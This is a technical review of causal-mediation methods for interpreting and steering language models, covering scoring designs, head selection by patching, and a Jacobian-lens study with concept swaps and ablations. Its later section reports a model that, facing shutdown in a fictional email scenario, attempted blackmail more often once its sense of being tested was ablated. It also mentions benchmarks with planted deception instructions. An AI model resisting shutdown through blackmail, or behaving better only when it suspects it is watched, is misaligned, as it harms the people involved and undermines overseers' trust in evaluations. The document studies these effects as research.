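| Design | Text the model is given | Effect measured |
|---|---|---|
| Score fixed responses | Two stored answers | Change in the log-odds of one stored answer over the other |
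| Compare next tokens on shared prefixes | One stored answer, cut off at each position in turn | Change in the next choice, given the same text so far |
| Clamp throughout free generation | Whatever the model writes | Total effect, including the part that passes through the text |

The log-probability of a stored answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. Because the answer is fixed, this score excludes any effect a clamp has through changed wording. It can also exaggerate small changes. If a clamp adds 0.02 to the log-probability of each token in a 100-token answer, the answer becomes e², or about 7.4, times as probable. But if that means its log-probability rises from −100 to −98, the model will still almost never write it. Averaging over tokens, as Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu did in their sycophancy experiment, stops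 longer answers from counting more but doesn't show what the model would write.

**Shared prefixes.** Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, used this design to trace how steering changes refusal in three models. They compared the steered and unsteered models' top choices for the next token at each position of a stored answer. Where the choices differed, the outcome was the logit of the steered model's choice minus that of the unsteered model's choice. They skipped positions where the choices agreed, so the score misses cases where steering makes a token much more likely but not the top choice. This selection also guarantees a positive total effect at every remaining position. The design is therefore better suited to finding which components mediate the effect than to measuring its size.

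Cheng and colleagues found that 8% to 11% of the connections between components were enough to recover 85% of the steering effect. Giving only the remaining connections their steered values recovered almost none of it. Freezing all attention weights lowered steering performance by 8.83%, so the steering vector worked mainly by changing what heads pass on rather than where they attend. These results concern how steering spreads through the model, which may differ from how an ordinary harmful prompt leads to refusal.

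**Free generation** comes closest to the behaviour that most claims are about. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu scored some sets of connections with both fixed text and free generation, so their results show how much the choice matters. The shares below are the part of each effect that remained when only the selected connections could transmit it. The last column is calculated from their refusal rates and average judge scores.

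| Effect carried | Fixed-text design | Share with fixed text | Share in free generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering against refusal | Shared prefixes | 87% | 93% |
| Steering against sycophancy | Shared prefixes | 92% | 98% |
| Instruction to be sycophantic | Stored answers | 77% | 91% |

All three shares are higher in free generation. One likely reason is that a partial effect can be enough to change a decisive word, and the model then continues the answer in the same direction. Another set of connections showed the reverse, recovering 86.5% of a refusal score at the end of the prompt but only 75% of refusals in free generation, although that test used just 16 prompts.

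### Generative Causal Mediation step by step

Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, used fixed responses to choose attention heads and free generation to test them. The method has six steps:

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ in one detail, such as "Respond in prose" and "Respond in verse" before the same question.
2. Generate a long response to each prompt and store both.
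3. Run the original prompt (prose) with one head's output replaced by its value from the contrasting prompt (verse).
4. Under this patch, subtract the log-probability of the stored prose response from that of the stored verse response.
5. Repeat for every head and all 50 pairs, then rank the heads by their scores.
6. Steer the highest-ranked heads while the model writes new answers.

Step 3 is denoising, despite the name "contrasting prompt", because the inserted value comes from the prompt that shows the behaviour. The formula doesn't subtract the score of the unpatched run, so a single head's score isn't an indirect effect. The ranking is still correct, since subtracting the same baseline from every head's score wouldn't change the order.

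Sankaranarayanan and colleagues compared this ranking with a probe-based one, which ranks heads by how well their activations distinguish the two kinds of response. They tested three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters, steering 12 different fractions of the heads at 10 strengths each. An answer counted as a success only if an AI judge gave it full marks for the intended behaviour, relevance and fluency. The table gives the average success rate over all 120 settings for steering by adding the average difference in activations between the two kinds of prompt, and for steering by overwriting the head's activation with a scaled average from the contrasting prompts.

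| Task and model | Difference added: patching | Difference added: probes | Average inserted: patching | Average inserted: probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, Qwen | 78% | 66% | 77% | 77% |
| Sycophancy, OLMo | 70% | 64% | 67% | 48% |
| Sycophancy, SOLAR | 79% | 71% | 46% | 61% |
| Verse, Qwen | 28% | 17% | 20% | 45% |
| Verse, OLMo | 34% | 12% | 16% | 11% |
| Verse, SOLAR | 46% | 15% | 13% | 33% |

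When the researchers steered by adding a difference, heads chosen with patching worked better than heads chosen with probes in all six cases. When they inserted an average, the heads chosen with probes did better in three cases and tied in one. Across all tasks and steering methods, including a trained one, patching averaged 40%, probes 34% and random heads 27%. The reported p-values are extremely small, but the researchers calculated them by treating 3,240 settings as independent pairs, even though those settings reuse three models and the same prompts.

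Choosing heads carefully hardly mattered for sycophancy, because steering a random 3% of heads could succeed on every prompt in the original dataset. The verse task is better evidence for the method, because random heads averaged only 11% to 17% when the researchers added a difference. But steering every head at once often worked about as well as steering selected heads, so successful steering doesn't establish that the selected heads are the ones the model normally uses.

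The sycophancy result is also narrower than its name suggests. The paired prompts presented a haiku with either "I love this haiku" or "I hate this haiku", and asked for a critique. The stored response was favourable in the first case and critical in the second, so both went along with the user. A head that carries the difference between these cases therefore carries the user's stated opinion. Steering it can make the model criticise a poem that the user loves, but this doesn't show that the model has become less inclined to agree with users. On a different sycophancy dataset, steering succeeded only 10% to 30% of the time.

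### The Jacobian lens and a broad mediation claim

Some mediation claims cover many behaviours at once. In the Anthropic study *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) argue that a small set of directions carries the concepts a model can report and reason with flexibly, while more automatic processing does not require these directions. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

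The directions come from the *Jacobian lens*. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in the residual stream at one position changes the final layer's stream at that position and later ones. They averaged this over positions and 1,000 ordinary prompts, which gives one matrix J per layer:

J = average of ∂(final stream at t′) / ∂(stream at t), for t′ ≥ t.

Multiplying J by the matrix that produces the logits gives one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the stream along the vector for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to output "spider" at the current position or a later one. The vectors don't depend on the outcome of any particular experiment, so they avoid the inflated effects that can come from training a direction to produce an answer.

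### Swapping two concepts within one run

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, the model must first identify the animal as a spider. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the coordinates for "spider" and "ant" at every position, the answer changed to 6.

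If v₁ and v₂ are the two lens vectors and c₁ and c₂ are the stream's coordinates on them, the swap replaces h with

h′ = h + (c₂ − c₁)v₁ + (c₁ − c₂)v₂.

Suppose the coordinates are 5 for "spider" and 1 for "ant". The swap makes them 1 and 5. A paired run on a prompt about ants might have produced 0.5 and 3, and activation patching would insert those values. The swap tests whether exchanging the coordinates can redirect the answer, not how much of a natural difference between two prompts passes through them. It doesn't measure a total effect, so a 70% success rate means that the answer changed on 70% of prompts, not that the coordinates mediate 70% of the effect.

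On 50 questions with a hidden intermediate step, the swap produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The "ant" vector might already contain some of the answer "6", so the researchers compared swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer itself. The concept swaps took effect a median of about 17% earlier in the layers, as one would expect if the model used the concept to work out the answer.

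Another experiment comes closer to mediation. For each intermediate concept, the researchers averaged activations over prompts that imply it and subtracted the average over all the concepts. They split the result into a combination of up to 25 lens vectors, which explained 10% to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. They then swapped each part over 90 prompts:

| Part swapped | Expected new answer |
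|---|---|
| Combination of lens vectors | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's lens coordinates held at their values from the unedited run | 6% |

The first row shows that the lens part is often enough to redirect the answer. The last two rows, which use a paired run, show that most of the remainder's effect passes through the lens coordinates, since holding these fixed removed 22 of the 28 percentage points. This is good evidence of mediation for an artificial change to the stream, but a natural change of prompt might also use routes that the edit doesn't reach.

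### Reasoning compared with automatic tasks

To test the other half of the claim, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model eight passages and swapped the lens coordinate for each passage's language for another language's. With Spanish swapped for French, the model named the language as French, and its example of an author in that language changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it continued the passage in Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks, so its presence alone didn't show whether the model used it.

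The swap covered only the question's tokens, so the model could still continue in Spanish by using the passage. A second experiment swapped coordinates at every position. When the model reported the length of a line, swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. The same swap didn't change where the model broke lines when it continued the text. However, number words were almost absent from the lens during that task, so the swap exchanged coordinates near zero, which changes very little. The result shows that line breaking doesn't rely on those number vectors, but the model could represent the count in another form.

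The lens has vectors only for single tokens, and the researchers acknowledge that some important concepts may not match any of them. In a broader test, they made the same swap, such as France for China, in questions about capitals, languages and continents, and ran similar tests for months, animals and numbers. The expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was made at double strength. Failures were most common where the original concept was weak in the lens.

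They also tested necessity by removing the ten most active lens vectors at each position across a range of layers. They spared vectors for words that the unedited model was about to produce, so that the ablation wouldn't simply block the output. The strongest version of the ablation reduced accuracy on the multi-step questions almost to zero, but performance stayed near normal on multiple-choice exams, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage. Performance on translation, summarisation and sonnet writing fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5.

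The same ablation left some tasks unaffected, so it didn't simply disable the model. This is stronger evidence than the comparison with random directions, which can be a weak control. But the affected tasks often need longer answers, where errors can accumulate. If an ablation has a 2% chance of spoiling each token, a one-token answer stays intact 98% of the time and a 50-token answer only 36%.

Written text can also replace part of the internal route. The ablation reduced performance on maths problems much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The researchers suggest that the model wrote down intermediate results instead of carrying them in the lens directions.

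Gurnee and colleagues admit that they can't predict whether an arbitrary task will count as automatic, and suggest that not needing the lens directions could serve as the definition. The claim that automatic tasks don't need those directions would then be true by definition. It is testable only if researchers classify the tasks before running the ablation.

### When the ablation changes what the model writes

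In another test, Sonnet 4.5 reasoned and acted freely as an email assistant in a fictional company, where it learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The researchers removed lens vectors for words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggest that the situation is a test. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

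Recognizing the test therefore seems to be one cause of the model's restraint, though the model still declined to blackmail in 93% of the ablated runs. The ablation could have affected the decision directly or by changing the reasoning the model wrote first. To separate these routes, one could give the ablated model the original reasoning and score only its final action, then give the unablated model the reasoning written under ablation.

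### Training the model on what it would say

If a model reasons with concepts it could put into words, training it to express certain concepts might change its behaviour even when nobody asks it to express them. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Haiku 4.5. They interrupted 10,000 partly completed tasks with a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" and trained the model to answer with a reflection based on Anthropic's written principles. They scored only the reflection, not the model's behaviour in the task.

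The researchers then tested the model without asking it to reflect. In one benchmark, it had to report on a task in which an agent had invented a software bug. In the other, the system prompt contained a hidden instruction to deceive the user. An AI judge scored the answers from 0 (openly honest) to 1 (clearly deceptive). To find out whether the new concepts caused the improvement, the researchers removed 176 lens vectors in the first benchmark and 63 in the second, all for words about ethics and reflection that had become more active after training.

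| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained | Untrained, ablated | Trained, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instruction | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

On the first benchmark, training lowered the score by 0.18, but by only 0.03 when the vectors were removed from both the trained and untrained models. The ablation thus eliminated 83% of the improvement without affecting the untrained model. The second result is weaker. Removing the vectors reversed 0.18 of the 0.33-point improvement, but it also made the untrained model worse by 0.10. With the vectors removed from both models, training still lowered the score by 0.25, so the ablation eliminated only 24% of the difference between them.

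The researchers conclude that the implanted concepts mediate the improvement. On the first benchmark, most of the improvement depends on the concepts' vectors, but removing a vector sets its coordinate to zero, which may not be its value in the untrained model. A direct test of mediation would run both models on the same text and set the trained model's coordinates to the untrained model's values. The reverse clamp would test whether the trained model's coordinates are sufficient to make the untrained model more honest.
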